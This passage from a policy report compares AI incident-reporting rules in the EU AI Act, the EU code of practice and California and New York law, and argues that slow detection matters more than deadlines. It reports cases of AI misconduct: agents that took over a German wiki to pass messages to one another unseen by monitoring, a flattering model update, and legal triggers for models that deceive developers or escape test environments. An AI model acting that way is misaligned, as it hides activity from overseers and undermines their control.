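| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026, but high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Article 55 since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
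| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | January 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to have almost nothing to apply to yet. The rules that decide which systems count as high-risk begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when those rules begin stay outside them unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty could therefore never cover an old model that nobody updates, which is the kind most likely to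 keep an old fault.

When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, reports usually go to the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of stronger central enforcement. Most other reports go to national authorities, which several countries have not yet appointed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Under the code of practice, after the first notice, companies must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. They may include several similar incidents in the report on the first incident, which suits an error that recurs in many places. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

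New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states define these incidents narrowly. California's list, as given by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It also includes a catastrophic risk that has become real, which an analysis for the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In New York, deception counts only if it clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

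CalMatters (2025) reported that California cannot release individual reports to the public through records requests, and that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report.

### The clock starts when somebody notices

A European Commission notice, *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. Yet all of these deadlines run from the moment a company knows of the incident, so they don't help it find out sooner. Under the code of practice the deadlines start even later, when the company knows or has good reason to suspect that its own model was involved, and by then part of the time taken to find the cause has already passed.

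The length of a reporting deadline matters little when detection is slow. If a reporting law had applied to the sepsis alarm, cutting the law's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved 12 days out of about four years, or less than 1%. Detection was fast for the flattering ChatGPT update, and OpenAI finished the rollback before a 15-day deadline would have expired.

Most of the errors in the previous section would not have to be reported. No death or serious injury has been traced to the goblins, the wrong average in a training library or the forgetful programming assistant. The hospital algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores might have to be reported in Europe as a breach of fundamental rights, but only after somebody had found the bias.

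A recent European case had both weaknesses. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and Reuters found that its leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission received a report but would not say when. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the code's deadlines applied. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which none of the monitoring in place had caught.

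A bill in the United States Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would deal with the first weakness. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists three triggers for reporting that need no proof of harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. According to the commentary, the reporting requirement would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. A company would have 72 hours to report, but that period would start only after somebody had noticed the incident.

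Other duties in the European rules are more likely to shorten the detection delay. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the organisations that use them. This is similar to the tally of sepsis cases that nobody kept for four years. Under the code of practice, signatories should look for incidents in media and police reports, social media posts and research papers, and tell users how to report problems directly.

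A direct reporting channel could lead to much earlier detection. In the first section's example, only one report in five reached somebody who took it seriously. If every report did, the error would first be recognized, on average, at use number 200 instead of 1,000. Such a channel helps only with errors that users can see.

### Do audits find errors sooner?

An audit examines a system's outputs, inputs or code whether or not anybody has complained. If audits come at fixed intervals and a fault begins at a random moment, the average wait for the next audit is half the interval. The tool that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make, on average, about 18 million faulty ones before a yearly audit and about 1.5 million before a monthly one. If the fault can be detected only from outcomes, the wait for those outcomes adds to the delay.

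The evidence from real cases is thin, since most of the audits came after the first complaints. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the assistant's session files, containing 234,760 actions. She found that the assistant was reasoning less deeply and had shifted towards editing code without studying it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, though the symptoms match well. Her audit measured a decline that users had only been able to describe. But Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, so this case does not show that audits find problems before users complain.

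Anthropic's check is better evidence for early detection. The company gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change that had cleared Claude's reasoning. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. A review that catches a bug before release reduces the detection delay to zero. But this was one bug, Anthropic already knew about it, and the company gave no rate of false alarms. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the faulty change.

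Records help only if somebody checks them. Austin's school district did not search its bus footage for Waymo's taxis until after the Atlanta incident. A weekly search could have found the first violation within days.

Records of which data a model wrote help mainly with finding the cause sooner and with the residue. OpenAI could search for goblins by name, but for a trait that leaves no visible sign, a developer would need to know which model had written each example. It could then replace the suspect model's answers, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with Gemini's. Labels also let Liu and colleagues track AI-written code over time.

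Legal duties to keep records give limited help in dating an unnoticed error. Signatories of the European code must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, but this covers only incidents a company already knows about. Dating an unnoticed error requires ordinary logs from before anyone noticed it, and storing users' conversations for a long time reduces their privacy.

A California law, AB 2013, has required companies since January 2026 to disclose more about their training data, according to CalMatters. Outsiders might learn from such a disclosure that a model was trained on CommonCrawl, but probably not whether its developer had first removed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from the data.
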